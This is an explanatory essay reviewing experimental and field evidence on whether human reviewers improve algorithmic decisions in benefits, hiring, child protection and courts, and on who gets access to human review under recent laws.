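Experiments on human review often test whether a machine's advice helps people, by comparing people who have the advice with people who don't. But a law that requires a human reviewer rests on the claim that the reviewer improves the machine's decisions. Testing that claim requires comparing the machine alone with the machine and a reviewer working together.

An experiment with benefits caseworkers allows both comparisons. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, whose answers experts had verified. A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion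 beside each question, and the researchers varied how many of the suggestions were wrong.

The suggestions helped, but caseworkers would have done better by copying every one. When at least 96% of the suggestions were right, caseworkers answered 76% of the questions correctly.

The caseworkers were also poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had wrong suggestions, caseworkers in the control group got 38% right. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5%. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which 75% of the control group answered correctly, compared with about 30% of those who saw a wrong suggestion.

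Applying the formula to these figures shows that caseworkers corrected 18.5% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and gave wrong answers in about 27% of the cases where its suggestion was right. At those rates, they would have improved on the chatbot only if it had been wrong more than about 59% of the time. They reported following its suggestions roughly 70% of the time however accurate it was, and their opinions of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy. More experienced caseworkers did little better.

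The test was harder than ordinary work in some respects. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, and the caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. Caseworkers who can consult the policy manual might catch more errors. But interruptions and backlogs might make them less attentive on the job, and 37% of participants failed an attention check even in the study.

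Reviewers seem to make fewer errors when software shows them where to look. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the paperwork behind debt claims. Courts give default judgments when the person being sued does not respond, so there is often nobody to point out a creditor's mistakes. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents, reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked faster on most of the checks. But few of the claims had defects, and some differences in how many defects reviewers caught were only one or two cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the assistant stops people from objecting to sound claims than that it helps them catch bad ones.

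When a language model reviews decisions, the effect on accuracy also depends on both the errors it corrects and the correct decisions it overturns. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that checked its own answers found more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the right answers, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from a different family of models found fewer errors but did improve accuracy. The self-checking model's wrong rejections did little harm because it usually gave the same answer again, whereas a caseworker's mistaken override takes effect as soon as she signs it.

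### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, as the GDPR and the AI Act assume it can. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to repay. In 2023 they showed pairs of these people to 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, who chose one person from each pair as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

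One group of professionals chose without help. A second group got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" program that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often they followed the advice. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Professionals without help slightly favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it became a preference for men. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair program did not remove bias based on nationality.

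The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the experiment did not test the generic program deciding alone. The professionals followed all the advice only weakly. Even when the program clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They therefore probably discriminated less than the generic program would have on its own, although they did not cancel its bias.

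Most of the reviewers would have earned significantly more by always following either program than they did by making their own choices. A reviewer who resisted the generic program's discrimination by ignoring its advice altogether therefore also lost accuracy. Ideally, reviewers would have rejected the program's preference for men and kept the rest of its advice, but that is difficult when each applicant comes with one overall grade.

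Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 participants, who said that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An employer cannot expect reviewers to stop discrimination if they believe the employer wants it.

Evidence from real recruiting is more favourable. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. A program recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could look through them or go straight to their own search. The recruiters did not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

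If recruiters had simply contacted the program's top candidates, women in the database would have been 70% as likely as men to hear from them. The figure was 81% when recruiters ignored the recommendations and searched for themselves, and 85% when they looked at the recommendations and then searched. Most of the improvement came from the search. The figure was 79% among candidates recruiters picked from the program's list and 88% among those they found afterwards. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the program's suggestions would have achieved only the smaller improvement, to 79%.

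Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for, partly by how hard the job seemed to fill, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of the gap between 81% and 85%. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong less often when a person had reviewed them, but the cases that reached a person may also have been different from the start.

The Danish figures also don't measure accuracy. Kaya and Bogers compare the people contacted with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they were suited to the job, and Jobindex does not know who was hired. A recruiter could bring the ratio closer to 100% even by choosing women carelessly.

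A third result is more worrying because advice from an AI gave people a bias they did not show without it. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people working without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI advised them, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

### Child protection

Some of the best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from American child-protection agencies, which must decide within minutes whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the latest reports. For randomly chosen families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

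Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although a difference that large could arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the scores had no effect. The combined measure of harm, which included several other kinds of hospital visit, also improved. The teams chose better among all the children rather than simply investigating those with the highest scores, and the agency did not carry out more investigations.

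The teams' notes suggest how they did so. When they had a score summarising the family's history, they talked more about who had custody, what had happened to siblings and how the situation had changed. The agency had deliberately kept details of the current allegation out of the program, so the workers knew what information they had that the program lacked. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

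This is good evidence that the program helped the workers. It is harder to say whether the workers improved on the program, because the law did not allow a comparison group in which the program decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the program, children seemed to do slightly better when workers decided with its help, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

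The workers and the program each seem to have made the other's decisions more equal. When workers couldn't see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other children with similar scores, and the gap largely disappeared when they could. The program alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. But only 170 of the children were Black, and although the gaps in harm between groups shrank by half or more, none of those reductions was statistically significant.

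A fault in the screening tool used in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, showed that workers can notice when a score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could read the family's records and had heard the caller's account, so a score that made no sense could stand out.

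However, the errors were mostly small, and the researchers defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the tool should have calculated. They could not tell whether correctly calculated scores accurately reflected the danger to a child. They also found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues later studied four years of decisions in the same county. They found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and that screeners reduced this gap to 9%. In interviews, screeners said that they looked at the whole case and adjusted for what the tool left out.

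### Judges and risk scores

Judges have used their discretion less successfully. When American courts began to use risk scores, reformers expected far fewer people to go to jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that later research found the number fell much less than expected or not at all, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

Those differences can produce a gap like the one in the example of residents and migrants. Alex Albright found in 2019 that racial disparities grew after judges received risk scores, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. As a result, one defendant could be released and another jailed even though the tool had treated them alike.

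Reviewers can also do badly on average even though some of them do well. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail decisions, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a small minority did better, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. A court that kept records of overrides and their outcomes could find out which judges' overrides tend to be right and learn from what those judges do.

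Randomised trials with judges are rare. Imai and colleagues ran one in which a judge saw risk scores for some defendants but not others, and the scores made little difference overall. Since only one judge took part, the result is weak evidence about judges in general.

In experiments with members of the public, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people predicted defendants' behaviour better with an algorithm's help than without it, but less well than the algorithm alone. They also used its advice in ways that increased racial disparities. Trained judges might behave differently, since online volunteers risk nothing by being wrong about a stranger. Drawing on such research, Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require, so he favoured oversight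 by institutions.

A 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. They tended to do better together when the person alone was better than the AI. This fits the child-protection trial, where workers had information that the program lacked, and the results from Los Angeles, where caseworkers mostly had less information than the chatbot.

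### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. Reviewers may act on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker signs the farm worker's refusal even though his payslips are in front of her. They may also fail to act because the software did not flag a problem, as when she overlooks a forged payslip.

Research described by De-Arteaga and colleagues links automation bias to time pressure, complicated tasks and reviewers' lack of confidence in their own judgement. People are less prone to it when they expect to answer for their decisions. So the caseworker with eight seconds for each file is likely to correct few errors. Her decisions may improve if she has to justify them to claimants, whatever value such justification has in itself.

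Better software may make the problem worse. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a good one, apparently because they stopped paying attention when they used the good one. If reviewers generally behave this way, then as software improves and makes fewer mistakes, they will correct a smaller share of them.

The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people disregard advice after seeing that it can be wrong, even if it is still better than their own judgement. Gaudeul and colleagues think this describes their recruiters and bankers better than automation bias does. But the same group of people can show both. The caseworkers in Los Angeles followed bad suggestions and rejected good ones because they could not tell them apart. Persuading them to trust the chatbot more or less would only have replaced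 one kind of mistake with the other.

Explaining an algorithm to reviewers does not reliably help them reject its poor recommendations. In an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, researchers described an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard such recommendations, even after working with an algorithm repeatedly and being told how it worked. An explanation of a score helps reviewers only if they know enough about the case to see what is wrong with the score.

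Reviewers may also trust a machine selectively, when its output matches what they already believe. In a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. That is reasonable if their judgement is good, since agreement between two independent sources is evidence that both are right. But a caseworker who believes that migrants hide income will accept a high score for a migrant and look for an innocent explanation when a resident gets the same score. Migrants are then less likely to get a second look, even when the scores are equally fair to both groups.

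Whether reviewers correct a mistake can also depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland judges who sometimes received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Victims may object to this pattern even if defendants welcome it.

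### A fair program and a biased reviewer

A common way to make software fairer is to hide from it which group each person belongs to. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show mathematically that this can fail, or even make decisions less fair, when a biased person makes the final decision.

Suppose equal numbers of residents and migrants make claims that look the same on paper, and 10% of the residents' claims and 12% of the migrants' are ineligible. The caseworker believes the figures are 15% and 25%. Software that ignores nationality estimates that 11% of such claims are ineligible. If she accepts this estimate, she will lower both of hers by nine percentage points, to 6% and 16%. She learns that she was too suspicious in general but learns nothing about the difference between the groups, so she still thinks migrants' claims are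 ten percentage points more likely to be ineligible.

If the software gave her a separate figure for each group, her estimates would move towards 10% and 12%, and the gap would shrink to about two points. If the software decided alone, ignoring nationality would remove the gap. So ignoring nationality makes the software fairer on its own but makes the caseworker's decisions less fair.

In the model, the gap that remains after the caseworker sees separate figures is a weighted average of the gap she expected and the gap in the data. The more data the software has, and the less sure she was beforehand, the more weight the data get. Separate figures reduce the disparity because she had overestimated the difference between the groups. If she had believed the groups did not differ, the figures would have introduced a disparity.

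Gillis and colleagues asked people to estimate how well others had done on a mathematics test, given their age, gender and education. Participants also saw an average score for similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave men higher estimates overall, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, this difference disappeared. The researchers call these results preliminary. Participants misunderstood how education and age were related to women's scores, but they did not seem to rate women below men with the same age and education.

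The Joint Research Centre's experiment fits this model only in part. Advice that ignored nationality did not remove the professionals' bias over nationality, as one would expect if it gave them no reason to change their minds. But advice that ignored gender reduced the difference between men and women.

The model also assumes that people revise their beliefs sensibly. A prejudiced caseworker might dismiss the separate figures, or remember only that migrants had the higher figure. The mathematics also leaves out the good legal and moral reasons not to let software judge people by nationality. An agency could avoid that problem by teaching caseworkers the true rates in training and keeping nationality out of the individual scores.

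### When nobody knows the right decision

Researchers could count mistakes in the Los Angeles experiment because experts had settled the correct answers beforehand. Many decisions about people can't be checked this way. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come back for trial if released.

This can make a reviewer look worse than she is. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score and 30 of them would flee if released. A judge notices things that the score leaves out and detains 40 of them, including 20 of the 30 who would flee. Of the 60 she releases, 10 flee, or one in six. A researcher who assumed that the detained defendants were as likely to flee as the released ones would estimate that about 7 of the 40 would have fled, and would conclude that she had jailed 33 people needlessly, when the true number is 20.

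The opposite assumption would be just as unsafe, because it would credit every judge with knowledge that only some have. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing cases randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges, or by calculating the best and worst results that the missing information allows. Grimon and Mills used hospital records as another precaution, because these can show a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. The records still miss harm that never leads to a hospital visit.

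Outcomes also don't show what a decision was supposed to achieve. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges who saw risk scores at sentencing were often lenient with young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. If the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, this leniency was a mistake. But many judges believe that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old, and if they are right, the score left out something important. Similarly, the child protection screening tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care, while the workers had to decide whether a visit would help. A high score might be a poor reason to visit a family that an investigator had seen the month before.

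The benefits agency has an easier task, because the law defines who is eligible and most of the facts are in documents. It could pay independent experts to re-examine a random sample of claims, including ones where the software and the caseworker agreed, without seeing either decision. The agency could then estimate how many of the software's mistakes caseworkers correct and how many mistakes they make themselves, both for people with steady wages and for seasonal workers like the farm worker. It would need a large sample to make precise estimates for a small group. If the software had an error rate of 8%, a sample of 500 seasonal workers would contain only about 40 of its mistakes, too few to tell whether caseworkers correct 30% or 40% of them.

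## Inclusiveness and who gets heard

Reviewers can correct a mistake only if the case reaches them. In the benefits agency, a caseworker signs every refusal, but the GDPR also lets organisations automate some decisions as long as people can demand human intervention afterwards. Under that arrangement, the people the software serves worst have their case reviewed by a person only if they manage to ask.

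### A hearing, a review and help

Suppose a cleaner's clients pay her in cash. She has no bank account, shares a phone with her sister and struggles to read the agency's letters. She is eligible for the benefit, but the software finds no record of her earnings and refuses her claim.

A person at the agency could have given her a *hearing* before the decision to let her explain how her clients pay her. After the refusal, an official could carry out a *review* if she asked for one. A hearing can prevent a wrongful refusal, whereas a review may come after she has missed a month's rent. She may be unable to use either without *help*, which someone could give at any stage, for instance by interpreting for her, filling in the form with her or asking her clients to confirm what they pay.

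When an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, some of what human involvement offers her is a matter of justice and some is a matter of comfort. A rough test is whether she could legitimately complain about going without it, even if she did not mind. The law entitles her to the money, so she could complain if nobody corrected the refusal, or if the agency's form kept her from claiming at all. She could also complain if the agency never let her supply a fact that only she knew. If hearing people is part of treating them fairly, the agency owes her a hearing even when she has nothing new to say. But if she could manage the form alone and just prefers dealing with a person, the help is a comfort. Comfort can still affect justice, because people who feel humiliated may give up claims they would have won.

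People who want a human involved often want both a better decision and considerate treatment. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes about a system for detecting illegal rentals, based on one proposed in Amsterdam. Eight expected civil servants to fill in what the software missed, which affects whether a warning is justified. Three mentioned empathy and politeness, which make a warning easier to bear whether or not the owner deserves it. One wanted to talk to someone who could understand "what I'm afraid of", which might be a request for sympathy or for a better decision.

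### What people regard as fair

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate procedures for making public decisions from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). The decisions depended on predicting where in a city violent crime was likely, whether an applicant would graduate from a school, or where a refugee would find work. Each participant read about all three settings but only one procedure, and did not learn how any case turned out. The table gives the average ratings.

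| Who decides | All settings | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| A human who has the algorithm's assessment and always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

Participants liked the combination of an algorithm and a thorough human best. But overall they rated a human who usually relied on the algorithm about as highly as a human working alone. The exception was school admission, where they clearly preferred an admissions board that did its own work. The differences were modest, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale.

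The thorough combination scored well partly because people expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked the algorithm alone, which they thought was about as accurate as a human alone. Some may have wanted a human for reasons other than avoiding mistakes, but the experiment does not show which ones.

Hearings also affect how fair a procedure seems, even when a machine conducts them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans learned about John Smith, who lost in every version. The 1,710 participants in the first experiment read that he was denied a refund for a camera, denied bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. In some versions John had a hearing, and in some the reasoning was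 described as easy to follow. When the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

The second experiment had 5,086 participants and covered only bail. Replacing the judge with an algorithm lowered the fairness rating by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised it by 0.29 and understandable reasoning by 0.30, and neither effect differed clearly between judge and algorithm. An algorithm that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a judge who offered neither, but less fair than a judge who also offered both.

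In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that the judge's advantage came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from feeling that John had a voice or that the judge understood him. By contrast, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that accuracy did not explain the dislike of algorithms. Their participants were not asked about thoroughness and did not read about anyone losing, which may account for some of the difference. The two studies leave it unclear what people think a machine lacks.

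For the cleaner, the important thing is how the program uses her explanation. A program that let her explain in her own language how her clients pay her, and then took this into account, would give her much of what she needs from a hearing. If the program recorded her explanation but left her score unchanged, she might feel just as satisfied until she learned that she had been refused.

In a survey of 223 people, Yurrita and colleagues compared software that sent warnings to property owners by itself with software that flagged suspicious properties for a civil servant to judge. People saw the civil servant with software as more able, benevolent and honest than the software alone. Benevolence ratings were still low, averaging −0.49 for the civil servant with software and −1.68 for software alone on a scale from −3 to 3. People who thought the decision-maker able and honest also tended to think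 the process fair, but benevolence made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the other two. Officials may therefore gain more trust by being competent and principled than by seeming kind.

Some earlier studies found that adding a human made no difference to perceived fairness. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this was because the human in those studies only supervised the software, whereas the civil servant in their study made the final decision.

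### Reassurance without protection

A procedure can seem fair without being fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Overall, participants thought the reviewed decisions were as fair as the human ones, even when the human barely examined the case. The researchers warn that this raises the risk of "human-washing".

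If claimants react in the same way, the caseworker who has eight seconds per file reassures them about as well as one who reads their payslips. An agency that measured success by surveys would have little reason to give her more time. Nominal review might even make mistakes harder to correct, because people who believe an official has checked their claim have less reason to challenge the result. The experiments did not test this, but an agency could by telling only some claimants how long the caseworker spent on their file and comparing how many in each group asked for a review.

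The review removed the whole difference in perceived fairness among white and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals, who may have had less confidence that an official's involvement would protect them.

Surveys also leave out many of the people for whom inclusiveness matters most. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 2% were over 65, and more than three-quarters had a degree. The survey about holiday rentals was also online, among people proficient in English, and all 21 people interviewed for that study had property to let. Someone like the cleaner is unlikely to appear in any of these samples. To find out whether she thought its procedure was fair, an agency would have to ask her in person, probably through an interpreter.

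Perceived fairness is still worth measuring because people who distrust an agency may not apply to it, and people who have used a system can point out faults its designers missed. But a high fairness rating does not prove that the agency pays eligible people or listens to them.

### Who reaches the human

To benefit from a review on request, the cleaner has to receive the refusal, understand it, know that she can object, do so before the deadline, and give the reviewer information relevant to her case. Small disadvantages at each step add up. Suppose claimants who are good at paperwork have a 95% chance of completing each step, and those who find it hard have an 80% chance. About 77% of the first group then complete all five, compared with 33% of the second.

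Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 people in each group, and reviewers correct 70% of the mistakes that reach them from either group. About 54 people in the first group get their money, but only 23 in the second. An audit of the reviewers' decisions would find no bias, because they treated everyone who reached them equally, but the review has still created a large gap between the groups.

Figures on requests for review are easy to misread. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people ask for a review and 40 of them succeed. The 80% success rate doesn't show that the software is usually wrong, because perhaps only people with very strong cases asked. The low number of requests also doesn't show that the other 950 people were content. To estimate how many of them were wrongly refused, the agency would have to re-examine a random sample of their claims. If 10% of the sampled refusals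 were wrong, about 95 people would have been wrongly refused without asking for a review, more than twice the 40 whom review helped.

The experiments on perceived fairness do not provide such figures, because their participants rated imaginary procedures and had not been refused anything themselves. Huq expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merit of the case. This is plausible, but an agency should test it against its own records. It could compare who appeals and who succeeds by language, disability, age and whether they applied online, provided it collects this information carefully and keeps it from the people deciding claims.

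People rarely contest a decision alone. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, a dissertation by Yurrita Semperena (2025), found that people's ability to contest decisions depends on their dealings with officials and third parties. The cleaner might need her sister to read the letter and an advice centre to write the objection. If she had to object personally through an online account, she would lose the help of both. The dissertation also reports that explanations and appeal mechanisms made decisions seem fairer, but having a human oversee the software had no detectable effect.

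The kind of human contact matters too. A telephone line helps people without internet access but is useless to many deaf claimants, who might do better with a chatbot. An interview can help someone with few records, but only if the official accepts other evidence, such as a client's word, instead of just asking again for the bank statements that the software could not find. Some recent migrants may avoid talking to any official for fear that it will affect their right to stay. An adviser from outside the agency may be better for them.

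A system can overlook basic facts about people even when their records are long and accurate, as the caregiver software did when it ignored an amputee's missing foot. The people affected may not know what was overlooked. A claimant has little to object to if the refusal cites only a "care needs score: 12", but could correct the mistake in a sentence if told that the assessor had entered "no foot problems".

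### Officials who keep people out

Human gatekeepers have often excluded people. Asylum judges have differed widely in how often they admit applicants, and social workers without risk scores investigated low-risk Black children far more often than others. An official at a counter can also turn someone away without recording it, whereas software normally logs each application.

People sometimes prefer machines for this reason. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants who saw a picture suggesting that Black citizens were under-represented in the local police preferred red-light cameras to a police officer for traffic enforcement. In a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students thought university admissions by an algorithm were fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment, policing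 was the only setting where a human alone had no advantage over an algorithm alone.

However, members of a group do not all share one view, and results differ between studies. Black participants in that experiment rated the procedures, including the one in which the algorithm decided alone, as more accurate than other participants did. An agency could not easily tell from these ratings whether to offer Black claimants a human or an algorithm, and it would be a mistake to assign people to either because of their race.

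An agency could reduce the power of gatekeepers by separating the intake of requests for review from the decisions on them. Software could accept every request, in any language and at any hour, and record what happened to it. A caseworker would decide the case but could not prevent it from being heard. If she handled one group's requests more slowly or rejected them more often, the records would help the agency detect it.

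### Whom recent laws leave out

California's SB 947 requires human corroboration whether or not anyone asks for it. But the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), protects only "employees".

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have protected "workers", including independent contractors. It would also have covered "deactivation", app companies' term for closing a driver's or courier's account. The record of changes in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the main provisions. "Deactivation" still appears in a clause about the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. Another amendment removed workers' right to sue for damages, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

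The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) that the Act does not protect independent contractors or other contingent workers. The Act defines "employ" broadly, as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", so a driver whose company had wrongly classed her as a contractor might still claim its protection. But she would first have to establish that she was an employee, which is hard for someone who has just lost her income.

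The Act also has gaps for employees. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, pay or working hours. A dismissed employee must receive the contact details of a person who can give more information, but has no right under the Act to have anyone reconsider the decision. A union can waive the Act in a collective agreement, but only if the waiver is explicit and the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

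Italy's decree covers hiring, but the loophole Dagnino pointed out excludes applicants whom software eliminates before the final decision. These applicants most needed a person to notice an unusual career or a gap caused by illness. Some may still be able to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if they find out that software rejected them.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for a human to reconsider it. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the reviewer must have training and authority, consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. But a company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

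That phrase could exclude people with little money. Suppose a review costs a lender $80, which is trivial beside the profit on a mortgage but may be more than the lender would earn from a $400 loan. If the test compares the cost of a review with what the customer is worth to the company, a mortgage applicant would get a human review, but someone borrowing $400 to repair a car would not. The test would protect poorer customers better if it also included what the applicant stands to lose.

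Colorado's reviews may also be hard to enforce for some time. Individuals cannot sue under the law, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a federal court order of 27 April bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the 14th day after the court rules on a request to block the law. The challengers need not make that request until Colorado has adopted its final rules. The law remains valid in the meantime, but a company that ignored a request for review would face little risk of enforcement.

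Legal 500 also describes an exception in California's privacy rules. Consumers can normally opt out of certain automated decisions, but a business can sometimes withhold this choice if it provides a qualifying human appeal. An appeal may be better than an opt-out for someone confident about complaining, since it can reverse a particular mistake. But the cleaner might find it easier to opt out at the start than to argue her case after a decision goes against her.

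### Reaching people who do not complain

An agency can include more people by contacting them first. When a refusal involves missing records, undelivered letters or a claimant who has not replied, a caseworker could phone or visit before the payments stop. Michigan's MIDAS, by contrast, took money from people who failed to answer a questionnaire. Contacting people this way costs more than running a complaints desk, so the agency might reserve it for decisions that could deprive someone of their home, food or medical care.

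The agency should also accept objections by post, telephone, in person and through a relative or adviser. If it keeps paying claimants while it reviews their cases, even those without savings can afford to object. It would lose some money to ineligible people who object only to delay a refusal, but could limit the loss by reviewing quickly.

A complaint by one person can help others if the agency looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Suppose the farm worker asks for a review, and the caseworker finds that the software misread his harvest wages. Another 60 seasonal workers have received the same refusal but have not complained. If the agency pays only him, human review has helped only the person who was able to complain. The agency can extend that help to the other 60 by searching its files for the same error and reopening their cases.

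## Control of single decisions and control of the whole system

Reopening the claims of the other 60 seasonal workers would correct refusals that were mistakes under the agency's own rules. A caseworker can do much less when the rules themselves are unjust. If a law took a year's benefits from anyone who declared $50 of earnings late, she could check the date and the amount, but she would then have to demand the money.

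A bad threshold is harder to notice because a caseworker can't detect it from any single file. For example, refusing every claim with a score above 60 might stop 1,000 claims, 400 of them from eligible people, while refusing only those above 80 might stop 300 claims, 30 of them from eligible people. The lower threshold would then prevent 330 more wrong payments but cause 370 more wrongful refusals. A caseworker looking at a claim with a score of 70 sees neither number. She may decide that claim correctly, but she can't work out from it where the threshold should be.

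The caseworker has even less influence over an unjust aim. If the director bought the software to cut spending by a tenth, regardless of how many claimants were eligible, a caseworker who restored many payments would defeat that purpose. The director could respond by giving her less time for each file or by limiting how often she may disagree with the score.

### People who set the goals and people who decide the cases

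In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish *strategic decision-makers*, who introduce a system and choose its goals, from *practical decision-makers*, who oversee its recommendations and make the final decision about each person. Their example is an employment service whose leaders adopt software to reduce unemployment. The software predicts each job seeker's chances and recommends, for instance, a training course, but caseworkers in regional offices decide who gets one.

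Tschiatschek and colleagues take the strategic goals as given and worry that reviewers will undermine them, perhaps without realising it. In a simulation based on Boston house prices, they trained a model to limit the influence of a neighbourhood's racial make-up and tax rate on its decisions. Changing only 1% of those decisions was enough to make the results fit a wide range of other priorities. Correcting decisions to match the historical data tended to make them less fair, because the data were biased. The simulation involved no real caseworkers, so it shows that reviewers could have these effects but not whether they usually do.

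Reviewers who can undermine fair goals can also undermine unfair ones. A sympathetic caseworker could excuse every late declaration that reached her. But she would help only the people whose files she happened to receive, while a colleague enforced the rule against others. She might also make the rule last longer, because the director would never see its worst effects.

Caseworkers may not see an injustice they produce together. Suppose one office approves 80% of claims and another 40%, and neither treats migrants differently from residents. If four-fifths of residents apply to the generous office and four-fifths of migrants to the strict one, the agency approves 72% of residents' claims and 48% of migrants'. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing reviewers statistics on decisions across the whole system. Those statistics would reveal the gap, but only someone in charge of both offices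 could close it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee investigated and called its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), and the government resigned in January 2021. Software helped select claims for officials to check, and for a time it used nationality as a sign of risk. But much of the harm came from people applying an "all-or-nothing" rule. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

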